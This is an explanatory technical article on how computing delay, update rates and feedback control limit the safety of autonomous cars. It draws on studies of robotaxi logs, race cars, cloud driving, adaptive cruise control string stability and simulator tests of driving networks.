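A camera chip outputs raw brightness values. Before a neural network can use them, the computer has to fill in colours, correct for the lens and resize the image. On the shuttles, capturing and preparing the sensor data takes up almost half of the delay, while planning the path takes very little.

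Neural networks then detect objects, and fusion software merges the results from the different sensors into one list. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses logs of more than 200 hours of driving by test cars of the robotaxi company Pony.ai. Perception took 74% of the computer's response time, mostly to process lidar data. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a camera-based system built from published algorithms, in which detecting objects, tracking them and locating the car took more than 94% of the computation.

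Moving data between programs and chips adds more delay. Saito and colleagues describe a production computer from the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility with two general-purpose chips, which each run more than 50 programs, and two chips that only run neural networks. A message within one chip arrives in less than a millisecond, but the time a message takes between chips varies. In an early version, the first chip had so much work that the engineers put the planner on the second, so every plan depended on the less predictable link between chips. They later moved less urgent tasks, such as reading signs and checking the cameras for dirt, to the second chip and moved the planner back to the first.

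### Waiting for the next cycle

Many programs start on a timer, so a result can wait up to a full cycle before the next program processes it. These waits add up along a chain of programs. Suppose three programs in a row each start every 100 ms and finish within their 100 ms deadline. If their timers are not coordinated, a new input can just miss the start of each program, wait 100 ms, and then take another 100 ms to process. The total delay can reach 600 ms even though every program meets its deadline. Yano and Azumi therefore list a limit on the whole chain's delay as a separate requirement from the individual deadlines.

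Fusion can lengthen the wait because it needs results from several branches. In the early version of the Sony Honda computer, the fusion program ran every 100 ms and waited for all of them. If the slowest branch normally finishes 5 ms before the fusion program starts and a busy street slows it by 6 ms, all the branches' results wait for the next cycle. The 6 ms slowdown then adds 100 ms to the delay. The worst case is the normal delay plus one full cycle.

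The engineers removed this wait by tagging the data with the time the front camera took the picture. Every program on the main path passes the tag along with its results. The fusion program no longer has a timer and starts as soon as it has inputs with matching tags. Results from the second chip may arrive late, so the software extrapolates them to the tagged time instead of waiting. The planner can also compute the age of its data from the tag. In the old design, the fusion program stamped its output with the time of merging, which made the data look newer than they were.

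The new design only works if the sensors are synchronized. In each 100 ms cycle, the camera takes three pictures and the lidar completes two scans, and a common trigger aligns them. When the engineers ran the system without the trigger, some programs overran their allotted time and others stopped before finishing. The old design worked better with unsynchronized sensors because its fusion program already realigned the data.

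With the trigger in place, the time from the camera's shutter to the finished plan averaged 296 ms, with a standard deviation of 15 ms, against a budget of 350 ms. The saving of up to 100 ms is inferred from the design, because the published measurements cover only the new version. Saito and colleagues took these measurements in fixed test scenarios and expect more variation in dense traffic.

### The slowest cycles

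If the delays on the Sony Honda computer followed a bell curve, about one cycle in 6,000 would exceed the budget, or one every ten minutes of driving. In practice, long delays are often more common than that, because programs sharing a processor delay each other. The computer on Yu and colleagues' shuttles takes 164 ms on average but has taken as long as 740 ms. At 5.6 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², a shuttle with the average delay can stop for an object 5 m away, while one with the longest delay needs 8.3 m.

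Tail latency, the delay in the slowest small share of cycles, is a better guide to safety than the average delay. Lin and colleagues recommend judging a system by the delay it exceeds only once in 10,000 cycles, or by the worst case. At ten cycles a second, a system exceeds that one-in-10,000 delay about every 17 minutes. *COLA* (2023) analysed two widely used driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, and also concluded that tail latency is the key factor for safety.

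Slow cycles are also more common when the road is dangerous. In the Pony.ai data, lidar perception took longer when objects were close and densely packed, because they reflect more laser light and so produce more data. The longest delays typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents, so an average that includes hours on quiet roads understates the delay in those situations.

A slow program can also create a backlog. Pony.ai's lidar delivered a scan every 100 ms. If perception takes 120 ms per scan, each scan waits 20 ms longer than the one before it, and the tenth scan after the first waits 200 ms. Zhao and colleagues found that the computer's response time rose much faster once lidar perception took longer than 100 ms. These overruns were either isolated or continued for more than 100 scans, over ten seconds of driving. Software can skip scans to stop the backlog from growing, but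 it then updates its picture of the road less often.

### Racing cars

Racing teams have measured these delays closely because their cars travel so far in a tenth of a second. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022), by the Technical University of Munich's team, describes the Indy Autonomous Challenge, in which nine university teams raced driverless cars that differed only in their software.

In *An Analysis of Software Latency for a High-Speed Autonomous Race Car*, Betz, Karle and colleagues (2023) studied software from this competition using trace points, which are markers in the code that record the time whenever the program reaches them. Trace points capture the delays between programs as well as the programs' running times. The researchers followed the data through perception, prediction, planning and control during fast laps, obstacle avoidance and races against other cars. Some relationships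 in the timings were linear and others were more complex, so the delay in one kind of driving does not reliably predict the delay in another.

The delay from sensor reading to driving command is longer than the running time of any single program, because each picture passes through several programs in turn. *The Autonomous Racing Software Stack of the KIT19d* (2020) reports that every program on a student race car completes a cycle in less than 50 ms, and that the neural networks typically take 13.5 ms. In 2025, the student car of Amaritei and colleagues took 277 ms from end to end. Cars in its competition reach about 30 km/h, so it travels at most 2.3 m in that time. The driverless cars that race in Abu Dhabi exceed 200 km/h and would travel 15 m.

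Amaritei and colleagues suggest that driverless cars are closing the gap to human reaction times, citing a German student competition in which cars drive circles on a marked course. The best driverless cars took 70% longer per circle than the best human drivers in 2019, and only 6.6% longer in 2025. These results are weak evidence about reaction times, because nothing unexpected happens on the course and it mostly tests how well the car steers at the limit of its grip.

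### A model that met its deadline only on paper

The driving models with the highest benchmark scores are often large and slow. For *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison installed several of them in a full-size car. Each plan from a model covers 4 s, and every 10 ms the car's controller uses the car's current position to steer towards the newest plan. The researchers therefore allowed up to 1.2 s for a plan to arrive.

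DriveVA, the highest-scoring model, met this deadline only if the researchers counted just the time its neural network took. The table breaks down the rest of its delay and compares it with LTF, a much smaller model that uses three cameras. The figures are medians, measured from the newest image for DriveVA and from the oldest of the three images for LTF.

| Stage | DriveVA | LTF |
|---|---|---|
| From the picture to the start of the network | 0.12 s | 0.70 s |
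| Neural network | 1.03 s | 0.06 s |
| Other processing and sending the plan | 0.34 s | about 0.01 s |
| Total | 1.50 s | 0.77 s |
| Time between plans | 1.5 s | 0.09 s |

DriveVA's extra time came from converting images to the viewing angle the model expects, compressing and decompressing them, and preparing and sending the plan. Most of LTF's delay came from waiting for the last of its three images to arrive. LTF produced about 11 plans a second, but each relied on an image about three-quarters of a second old.

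With DriveVA, the controller worked with pictures that were more than 1.50 s old on average. The software sampled a picture every 0.5 s and started a new plan only with a picture taken after the previous run had ended. Because the network needed slightly more than 1 s, a new plan arrived every 1.5 s. Each picture was 1.5 s old when its plan arrived, and the plan was used for another 1.5 s, so the picture should have been about 2.25 s old on average during use. The researchers measured a median of 2.26 s. The car was limited to 5.4 km/h in this test and moved at most 3.4 m in that time, but at 50 km/h it would have moved 31 m.

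Laboratory timing also underestimated the delay in the car. ReCogDrive, another large model, took 0.51 s in the laboratory. In the car, on the same type of graphics processor, it took 0.63 s, and 1.33 s when the car's usual software and display programs were also running.

In a later test, on a 143 m route at up to 4 m/s, DriveVA finished none of its five trips, while three models that met the deadline finished 14 of their 15 trips. The delay may not have been the main reason for DriveVA's failures. In the slower test, a rater who did not know which controller was driving blamed one of the safety driver's seven takeovers on an outdated command and four on errors in the plan. ReCogDrive also failed all five trips on the 143 m route, although it missed the deadline by only 4 ms.

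### Where the 100 ms target comes from

Engineers often aim for a computing delay below 100 ms. Lin and colleagues argue that a human driver's fastest possible action takes 100 to 150 ms, and that an automated car should react faster than a human. They add that the figure matches published material from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Udacity, an online school that built a self-driving car.

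The comparison requires much faster reactions than ordinary driving, for which Lin and colleagues give reaction times of 600 to 850 ms. They also acknowledge that the actual requirement was still largely undefined.

The 100 ms figure also has other origins. By 2016, engineers conventionally allowed at most 100 ms for safety messages between vehicles, according to *Safe Human-Inspired Mesoscopic Hybrid Automaton for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) derives the figure from a planner that runs ten times a second and should finish each decision within its own cycle. But a planner can run ten times a second and still take more than 100 ms per decision, as the one in the Sony Honda computer does. Each stage only has to finish within a cycle, because otherwise a backlog would build up.

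None of these arguments is based on how far the car can see or how hard it can brake. At 50 km/h, cutting the computing delay from 300 to 100 ms shortens a stop by 2.8 m, and cutting it further shortens the stop at the same rate. Some driving software fails abruptly beyond a certain delay, but that limit depends on the software. In the simulator tests of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026), driving was still good at 100 ms of added delay and collapsed by 200 ms.

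### Driving from the cloud

Parsa and colleagues studied whether cars could leave the driving to a data centre, which could share expensive processors among many cars. They modelled this for New York City with two limits on delay. Commands for immediate steering or braking must return to the car within 100 ms. Slower planning may take 300 ms, but only if an on-board system can handle emergencies in the meantime. The delay may exceed its limit in at most one decision in 100,000, or about once in three hours of driving.

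In the model, sending data to the mobile network takes at most 4 ms, passing it on to the data centre takes up to 10 ms, and returning the answer takes 1 or 2 ms. Cars must also wait for a turn to send, and this wait grows from almost nothing to more than 50 ms when many cars share one mobile cell.

The largest driving models take longer to compute a driving command than the whole time budget allows. They produce their reasoning and the car's path piece by piece, and the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every piece. In the example, 16 pieces of reasoning need 15.6 gigabytes each and 17 steps of the path need 22.9 gigabytes each, 639 gigabytes in total. A processor from 2025 can read about 5,600 gigabytes a second, so reading alone takes 114 ms. Other fixed delays bring the total to between 132 and 164 ms, excluding the time to send data over the network.

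Parsa and colleagues tested 432 combinations of network, fleet size and division of work for such a model. In 2026, none met the 100 ms budget and 293 met the 300 ms budget. The team expects faster memory to bring the fixed delays below 100 ms in 2027. Even without faster memory, storing the parameters with half as many bits would roughly halve the 114 ms.

Some of the model's assumptions favour the cloud. It allows 5 ms for camera exposure, lidar scanning and aligning the readings, but a rotating lidar needs 50 to 100 ms for one turn. It includes 3 ms for checking and issuing the command and no time for the brakes to act. In the Wisconsin car, nearly half a second of DriveVA's delay came from work outside the neural network. Driving from the cloud within the 100 ms budget would probably be harder than the model predicts.

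### The same delay in two scenes

Zhao and colleagues argue that engineers cannot judge whether a computer is fast enough from a single figure, whether an average or a worst case, because the time available depends on the scene. In one incident, a white SUV sped through a junction as a Pony.ai car was about to enter it. The computer recognised the SUV within one lidar interval and the car braked hard. A slightly longer delay would have gone unnoticed on an empty road, but the researchers conclude that here it would have caused a crash.

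According to the stopping-distance formula, a shorter delay prevents a collision only when the obstacle appears at close to the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² and has a total delay of 0.2 s needs 16.6 m to stop. If an obstacle appears 30 m away, the car stops with 13 m to spare, and cutting the delay to 0.1 s adds only 1.4 m to that margin. If the obstacle appears 16 m away, the car hits it at 10 km/h, and cutting the delay to 0.1 s would prevent the collision.

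Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety Score*, the published version of the study, turn this idea into a measure. They first calculate a response-time window θ, the longest time the computer can take before the car can no longer avoid the other vehicle. If t is the computer's actual response time, the score is

k × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)]

The coefficients α and β depend on the speeds and accelerations of the two vehicles. They come from a safe-distance rule by Mobileye, in which the distance a car needs is αt² + βt plus a constant. The bracket is therefore the car's spare distance in metres, or its shortfall if t is longer than θ. The weight k is larger when there is a shortfall, for example 0.1 instead of 0.05, because most of the emergencies in the road tests happened when t exceeded θ. Making a computer faster when t is already below θ improves the score only a little.

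The choice of measure affects how engineers design the computer. Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the software between the main processor and the graphics processor. One design ranked best by their score, but a different one ranked best by each of average, tail and maximum delay. This shows only that the measures rank the designs differently. Better support for the score is that it agreed with the probability of collisions in Pony.ai's simulator, which replays road tests. However, company engineers helped design the score, and the simulator belongs to the company.

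The score also depends on what the other vehicle does next. The software calculates the window by extrapolation, assuming that both vehicles will keep their present motion.

### A budget for one car

Suppose a car with the Sony Honda computer is travelling at 50 km/h, its controller runs every 30 ms, as Autoware's does, and a command takes 1 ms to reach the brakes, as on Yu and colleagues' shuttles. The brakes take 0.3 s to reach full force in the typical case and 0.6 s, the legal maximum, in the slow case. Half of that time counts as delay.

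| Part of the delay | Typical | Slow | Distance in the typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next picture that starts a cycle | 50 ms | 100 ms | 0.7 m |
| From the shutter to the finished plan | 296 ms | 350 ms | 4.1 m |
| Wait for the controller, and the message to the brakes | 16 ms | 31 ms | 0.2 m |
| Brake build-up | 150 ms | 300 ms | 2.1 m |
| Total | 512 ms | 781 ms | 7.1 m |

On a dry road with full braking at 7 m/s², the car stops in 20.9 m in the typical case and 24.6 m in the slow one. The slow values will rarely all occur together, but 350 ms is a budget rather than a proven maximum, so the delay could be longer.

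The computer starts a cycle only every 100 ms, so a faster camera alone would not shorten the first wait. Starting cycles twice as often would save 25 ms on average, or 0.35 m of travel. Halving the time from shutter to plan would save 2.1 m, and brakes that reached full force in 0.1 s would save 1.4 m.

Waiting for three consecutive detections before braking raises the typical total delay by two cycles, to about 0.7 s, and the stopping distance to 23.7 m. Without that wait, a car with only 18 m of visibility ahead has to stay below 46 km/h in the typical case and 41 km/h in the slow one.

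## How delay and update rate limit steering and speed control

In an emergency stop, delay adds to the stopping distance once. But steering and speed control involve continual corrections, and each correction changes the next measurement. Corrections that come too late can make the error larger.

### Why late corrections make a car weave

A lane-keeping system measures how far the car is from the middle of the lane, steers towards the middle, and measures again. Engineers call this feedback control. It works without identifying the cause of the error, since the same correction deals with a gust of wind or a sloping road.

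Suppose the system moves the car sideways at a speed proportional to the measured offset:

dy/dt = −k · y(t − τ)

Here y is the offset, τ is the total delay, and k is the gain, which sets how strongly the car reacts. The formula assumes the car can change its sideways speed instantly. With a gain of 6.3 per second, a car 10 cm to the right of the middle moves left at 63 cm/s. Without delay, it slows as it approaches the middle and is 1.5 cm away after 0.3 s.

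With a delay of 0.3 s, the car reaches the middle after 0.16 s, but the system is still using measurements that show it 10 cm to the right. The car therefore keeps moving left at full speed and ends up 14 cm left of the middle. It then swings about 18 cm to the right, and each later swing is about 28% wider than the one before. With a delay of 0.1 s, the car overshoots by only 1.4 cm and then settles.

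A weaker steering correction also stops the weaving. With a gain of 1.2 per second, the car never crosses the lane centre, even with a delay of 0.3 s. But it starts back from a 10 cm offset at only 12 cm/s, and a steady side wind pushes it further off centre than it would with a higher gain.

### Phase lag and phase margin

Engineers describe weaving by its frequency f, the number of full swings per second, and divide each swing into 360 degrees. A delay of τ seconds shifts a swing by a fraction f·τ of a cycle, so the phase lag is

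lag = 360 · f · τ degrees

For a 1 Hz oscillation, a delay of 0.1 s causes a phase lag of 36° and 0.3 s causes 108°. For a slow drift that takes 10 s to go back and forth, 0.3 s causes only about 11°.

The car's motion adds another 90° of lag, because its offset peaks a quarter of a cycle after its sideways speed. If the total lag reaches 180°, a correction meant to oppose the swing arrives half a cycle late and pushes the car further in the direction it is already moving.

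Whether the swing then grows depends on the strength of the correction. The system corrects slow swings strongly and fast ones weakly, because in a fast swing the car changes direction before it has moved far. At the *crossover frequency* the correction is exactly as large as the swing. In the example this frequency is k/2π, or 1 Hz. The *phase margin* is the amount by which the total lag at the crossover frequency f_c falls short of 180°:

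phase margin = 180° − 90° − 360 · f_c · τ

If the margin is negative, the weaving grows, and with a small positive margin the car swings several times before it settles. Designers often aim for a margin of about 45°, for which the equation gives f_c = 1/(8τ).

| Total delay | Phase margin at 1 Hz | Highest crossover frequency with a 45° margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 54° | 1.25 Hz |
| 0.2 s | 18° | 0.63 Hz |
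| 0.3 s | −18° | 0.42 Hz |
| 0.5 s | −90° | 0.25 Hz |

Halving the delay therefore lets the car correct its path twice as quickly. Textbooks give similar limits on the crossover frequency f_c for a given delay τ. *Loop Shaping*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, uses 2π·f_c·τ < 0.8 as a simple rule and 1 as a rough ceiling. MIT's *Nonminimum Phase Systems* also gives 1 as the practical ceiling but calls 0.6 more reasonable. For a delay of 0.3 s, these rules put the highest crossover frequency between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz.

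Delay limits the gain even in systems that would otherwise be stable at any gain. Frazzoli (2010), in *Time delays*, gives the example of a simple process with a time constant of 1 s, which becomes unstable at a gain of 2.26 when there is a delay of 1 s.

Real steering is harder to control than the example because turning the wheels changes the car's heading, which then changes the offset. This adds a second lag of 90°, which leaves no margin. A common remedy is to steer according to where the car would be a short time ahead if it kept its current heading. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) simulates a driver who looks 0.9 s ahead. Looking ahead by a time T removes arctan(2π·f·T) of the lag at frequency f. For 0.9 s at 1 Hz, that is 80°, or most of the second 90°.

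Delay is most dangerous when an error grows by itself. For example, a stick balanced upright on a hand falls faster the shorter it is. Bernhardsson and Åström calculate that a person with a nerve delay of 0.07 s can reliably balance a stick only if it is longer than about 0.5 m. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 s could balance one of 4 cm. A car in ordinary driving is much easier to control, but when its rear tyres lose grip, the slide can grow by itself. Stability control therefore needs a short delay, which it gets by measuring the car's rotation and wheel speeds directly instead of using a camera.

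### Holding a command between updates

A computer issues commands at intervals, and the steering or brakes hold each command until the next one arrives. The command in use at any moment therefore arrived, on average, half an update period earlier. Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén derive this delay in *Computer Control* from the formula for holding, (1 − e^(−sh))/(sh), where h is the update period and s is the frequency variable that control engineers use. For short periods, the expression is nearly equal to e^(−sh/2), the formula for a delay of h/2.

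With 10 updates a second, holding adds 50 ms of delay. The budget in the previous section already includes this half period, as the average wait for the next picture. A slow program can add more. MIT's *Digital Control Basics* (2010) calculates that the delay is half a period if the computer sends its command immediately after the measurement, and one and a half periods if it waits until the end of the cycle. Waiting makes the delay longer but constant, which is easier to allow for in the design than the shorter, varying delay that comes from sending each command as soon as it is ready.

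Holding each command until the next update adds a phase lag of 180° times the crossover frequency divided by the update rate. If the computer updates 15 times per cycle of the crossover frequency, the lag is 12°. MIT recommends about 15 updates per cycle of the bandwidth, which is the highest frequency at which the control loop still works well and is usually close to the crossover frequency.

Wittenmark and colleagues give two rules for how often a controller should update. A controller designed as if it ran continuously and then programmed into a computer should update about 45 to 125 times per cycle of the crossover frequency. This limits the loss of phase margin to 5–15°, including the loss from the filter that smooths the measurements. A controller designed for discrete updates from the start needs only 10 to 60 updates per cycle.

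### Why brakes need faster updates than planners

Brake and steering controllers typically run 50 to 1,000 times a second, and planners about ten times. The sampling rule explains most of the difference. A car with a total delay of 0.3 s can correct its path at no more than about 0.4 Hz, so a planner running at 10 Hz updates 24 times per cycle. Running the planner at 100 Hz would reduce the lag caused by holding each output until the next update from 7.5° to less than 1°. That would help only a little, because the delay causes 45° of lag at the same frequency.

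A steering motor that can follow commands up to 5 Hz needs 75 updates a second by MIT's rule, and 225 to 625 by the stricter of Wittenmark and colleagues' two rules, which calls for 45 to 125 updates per cycle. Anti-lock brakes have to react faster. If their control loop has to work at 10 Hz, 50 updates per cycle means 500 a second, which is possible because the loop does not wait for camera data.

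Disturbances are another reason for a high update rate. Wittenmark and colleagues point out that a controller can follow a new command at a fairly low rate because the computer issues the command at the start of a cycle. But a gust or an icy patch can begin just after a measurement and affect the car for a whole cycle before the controller responds.

The actuator, the part that turns a command into motion or force, limits the useful update rate. A brake with a time constant of 0.1 s delivers 71% of the variation in requested force when the request rises and falls 1.6 times a second, 10% at 16 times a second, and 1% at 160. Raising the update rate from 100 to 1,000 Hz cuts the average delay from holding each command by 4.5 ms, which is small compared with the brake's 100 ms lag.

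MTS, a manufacturer of hydraulic test machines, says in *optimum sample rate* that control of such a machine improves with the sampling rate up to about 50 times the machine's bandwidth. At much higher rates, control gets worse because the computer's rounding errors begin to matter. For the brake in the example, 50 times the bandwidth would be 80 Hz.

Running the controller faster does not give it newer perception results. The control software in *Beyond Planning* runs at 20 Hz, but between perception results its only new measurements are of the car's own speed and rotation.

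### Damping in a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control is also a feedback loop, and in a line of cars using it, each car responds to the one ahead. If the first car slows by 5 km/h, the second by 6 km/h, and the slowdown keeps growing, a car far back in the line may have to stop. Engineers call a line *string stable* if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car.

Most cruise control systems aim for a constant time headway, so the gap grows with speed. A simple controller sets the acceleration to

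k_v × (speed of the car ahead − own speed) + k_p × (actual gap − desired gap)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus h times the car's speed, where h is the time headway. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, calculate how much of a disturbance each car passes on when its acceleration responds after a delay τ. It never passes on more than it receives if

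k_v + h·k_p ≤ 1/(2τ) and k_v + h·k_p/2 ≥ 1/h

The upper limit on the gains keeps the car from overreacting to old measurements. The lower limit makes it respond to a speed change before the gap has drifted far. Since k_v + h·k_p is larger than k_v + h·k_p/2, both conditions can hold only if 1/h is smaller than 1/(2τ), and so

h > 2τ

The delay in the formula is the sum of the sensing, computing and brake delays, because the car's acceleration always depends on measurements that old. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) proves a matching result for a controller that builds the delay into its desired gap. A line of cars using this controller is string stable if and only if the headway is at least twice the delay.

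With a delay of 0.3 s, the headway has to exceed 0.6 s. Both conditions hold if k_v = 1 per second, k_p = 0.2 per second squared and the headway is 1 s. If the leader's speed then rises and falls by 10 km/h every 19 s, each follower passes on 97% of the variation in the speed of the car ahead, and the seventh follower's speed varies by 8.3 km/h. With the same gains and a headway of 0.5 s, each follower passes on 106%, and the seventh's speed varies by 15 km/h.

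At 120 km/h, a headway of 0.6 s is a gap of 20 m, twice the 10 m that a follower with this delay needs to avoid hitting a leader that brakes equally hard. A line of cars can therefore be safe from this kind of collision and still amplify small changes in speed into a traffic jam.

*About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) proves that, even without delay, no ordinary linear controller that reacts only to the distance to the car ahead can both keep that distance constant and damp disturbances. Making the gap grow with speed removes this obstacle but takes up more road. Allowing 10 m per car for its length and the standstill gap, a lane at 108 km/h carries about 3,300 cars an hour at a headway of 0.75 s and about 1,000 at 3.2 s.

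Delay also affects safety directly. *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) simulates a car ahead that stops suddenly. A following car with a short response lag keeps its intended distance, but with a longer lag and the same controller, it gets too close. Above a critical lag, no choice of controller gains is safe.

### Tests of production cars

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each test car used its adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car that changed speed in set patterns. The team recorded over 1,200 miles of driving, then fitted a model much like the controller above to each car's behaviour. All seven fitted models amplified disturbances at both the shortest and the longest following settings.

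The fitted delays ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 s. The team allowed values only up to 1 s, and several were just below that limit, so the real delays may have been longer. The fitted delays also include any time the car spends smoothing its radar readings. At its shortest setting, one car kept a headway of 0.82 s, far below the 1.9 s required for its fitted delay of 0.95 s.

Another car at its longest setting had a headway of 2.0 s, 13 times its delay of 0.15 s, but it still amplified disturbances because its gains were too low. The lower limit on gains requires k_v + h·k_p/2 to be at least 0.50 per second, and this car reached 0.14. Designers keep gains low for a smoother ride (see the section on reaction times).

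Seven identical cars, all at their shortest following setting, then drove in a line behind a leader traveling at 50 mph. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last one slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph.

These cars are now old, and the study did not compare them with human drivers, who also cause traffic jams by overreacting. Gunter and colleagues note that cruise control could still be an improvement on human driving. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) had found the same instability in a 2015 electric car.

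Radio links between cars would allow shorter gaps, because a car would receive the acceleration of the car ahead at once, while its own sensors can take several tenths of a second to measure it. Ma and colleagues show that if each car responds to this acceleration with a gain k_a below 1, the minimum headway falls to 2τ/(1 + k_a). With a delay τ of 0.5 s and k_a = 0.5, it drops from 1 s to 0.67 s. Receiving data from several cars ahead lowers it further.

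### Steering for the road ahead

Feedback responds to an error only after it has appeared. A *feedforward* controller responds to a cause of error that it can detect or measure in advance. In steering, the main example is the shape of the road ahead.

Suppose a car at 90 km/h enters a bend with a radius of 300 m. To stay in its lane it needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or 2.1 m/s². If it keeps going straight, it is 9 cm off course after 0.3 s and 1 m off course after 1 s. A camera can detect the bend long before the car reaches it, so the software can calculate the steering angle in advance. If it sends the command 0.3 s early, when the car is 7.5 m from the bend, the wheels turn as the bend begins.

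A slightly old image is good enough for steering along a road, because the road does not move. Software can shift the image by the distance the car has travelled since it was taken. If the software's estimate of the delay is wrong by 20 ms, a car travelling at 25 m/s starts to turn 0.5 m too early or too late. Its heading is then off by about a tenth of a degree, and it drifts sideways at about 4 cm/s, which feedback can easily correct.

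Wittenmark and colleagues explain that feedforward requires the inverse of a model of the system to calculate the command that produces a wanted motion. Exact inverses often do not exist, so engineers use approximations. If the tyres have less grip than in the model, or a gust hits the car, it leaves the planned path. Feedback has to correct the resulting error, within the limits that the delay sets.

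### Predicting the car's own motion

A car can also compensate for the delay by calculating where it is now. The best-known method is the *Smith predictor*, which dates from 1957. The software runs a model of the car alongside the real one and gives both the same commands. It then adds the model's recent movement to the latest measurement:

estimated present position = measured position from τ seconds ago + (model's position now − model's position τ seconds ago)

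In the lane-keeping example with a 0.3 s delay, the car has halved its 10 cm offset after 0.11 s. The camera data still show 10 cm, but the software's model of the car predicts that it has moved 5 cm since the data were captured. The software therefore reacts to an offset of 5 cm and slows the sideways movement. If the model is exact, the car moves as it would without delay and does not weave.

*Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) applies the method to remotely driven cars, where the network delays both the video and the driver's commands. It shows that a perfect model moves the delay outside the control loop. The car still carries out each steering command late, but the delay no longer reduces the phase margin. If the car controls its own speed, the speed loop has no network delay.

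The original method has trouble with systems in which small errors keep growing, as they do when a slightly wrong heading carries a car steadily further off course. *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025) addresses this by correcting the measured position and heading with a simple model of how a car moves. In simulations with several controllers, disturbances and wrongly estimated delays, the correction improved control every time. The study did not test it on a real car.

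An error in the model matters less when the delay is short. In the example the car moves 8.5 cm in 0.3 s, so a 10% model error misplaces it by less than 1 cm. However, the model can't account for a disturbance that began after the last measurement. A gust that pushes the car sideways at 1 m/s² moves it 4.5 cm in 0.3 s before any measurement shows it. A variable delay also causes errors unless the software can determine how old each measurement is, for example from a time tag like the one in the Sony Honda computer.

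Road preview and the Smith predictor forecast only the car's own motion. They work because the road doesn't move and the software has a record of every command it has sent to the steering and brakes. It has no such record for the driver ahead or a child at the kerb, either of whom may change course at any moment.

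## How much delay driving software tolerates, and how it compensates

The stability limits in the previous section apply to controllers whose equations engineers know. No formula gives the limit for a neural network that learned to drive from examples, so researchers look for it by adding delay in a simulator until the simulated car crashes.

### Putting delay into a simulator

Simulators usually hide delay. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulator sends a camera picture, stops its clock while the driving software computes, and continues when the command arrives. Software that needs two seconds per decision then drives as if it needed no time. CARLA can also let its clock run, but drawing the scene takes so much computing that the simulator falls behind and applies commands at the wrong moments. To avoid this, *Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues) ran the simulator in steps of less than 5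 ms and held back each command until the simulated clock had advanced by as much time as the software took to compute it. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) uses a coarser method. If the network needs longer than one simulation step, the car keeps its old steering, throttle and brake settings for the extra steps.

*DriveWLA* (2026) tests a large model that needed 1.7 s per plan, both with the simulation clock stopped during planning and with it running. On the same 436 scenarios, the model scored 41.5 with the clock stopped and 29.4 with it running. A faster setting, which took 1.6 s per plan, scored 38.4 and 26.3, so the slower, more accurate setting scored higher in both conditions. With the clock running, the car completed less of its route but scored higher on collision avoidance, perhaps because it met fewer hazards by covering less ground.

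### Where driving breaks down

In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Qitao Weng and Heechul Yun tested a network that turns a single camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. It drove four routes in two simulated towns, each with three levels of traffic. Each new command took effect after a delay the researchers chose, and the car kept following its previous command until then.

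With delays of up to 100 ms, the network finished 92 to 100% of its runs, depending on its settings, and collided in at most a quarter of them. At 150 ms, collisions became much more common. At 200 ms, it finished 0 to 8% of its runs and collided in 83 to 100% of them.

Each percentage comes from only 12 runs, so 8% is one run. The drop from at least 11 finished runs to at most one is too large to be chance, but 12 runs are too few to tell exactly where between 100 and 200 ms the driving fails.

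Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, tested their own driving model on a larger scale. They drove each of the 220 CARLA routes in Bench2Drive three times at each delay. The driving score, out of 100, falls with collisions and other offences. The table compares the two experiments. Its fourth column gives the average age of the image on which the car's current command is based.

| Study | Added delay | Time between commands | Average age of the picture | Result |
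|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and Yun | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 92–100% of runs finished |
| Weng and Yun | 200 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 0–8% of runs finished |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | 100 ms | 50 ms | Score 80.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | Score 75.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 ms | 500 ms | 750 ms | Score 50.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,500 ms | Score 11.3 |

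Both teams increased the time between commands along with the delay. When the interval and the delay are both 200 ms, a picture is 200 ms old when its command takes effect and 400 ms old when the next command replaces it. If Weng and Yun had kept issuing a command every 50 ms, the picture's average age at that delay would have been 225 ms instead of 300 ms. Their test fits software that starts a new decision only after finishing the last one. It probably overstates the harm from delay for a computer that works on several pictures at once, like Sony Honda's.

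The two effects can be separated only at the smallest delays. Wang and colleagues' model decided every 100 ms both with no added delay and with 100 ms of it, so the loss of 4.7 points between those two conditions comes from delay alone. Successful runs fell from 372 to 344 out of 660, then to 110 at 500 ms and 6 at 1,000 ms.

Scores fell more gradually in this experiment than in Weng and Yun's, but the two experiments used different networks, routes and measures. The phase lag explained in the previous section is one likely reason both networks failed.

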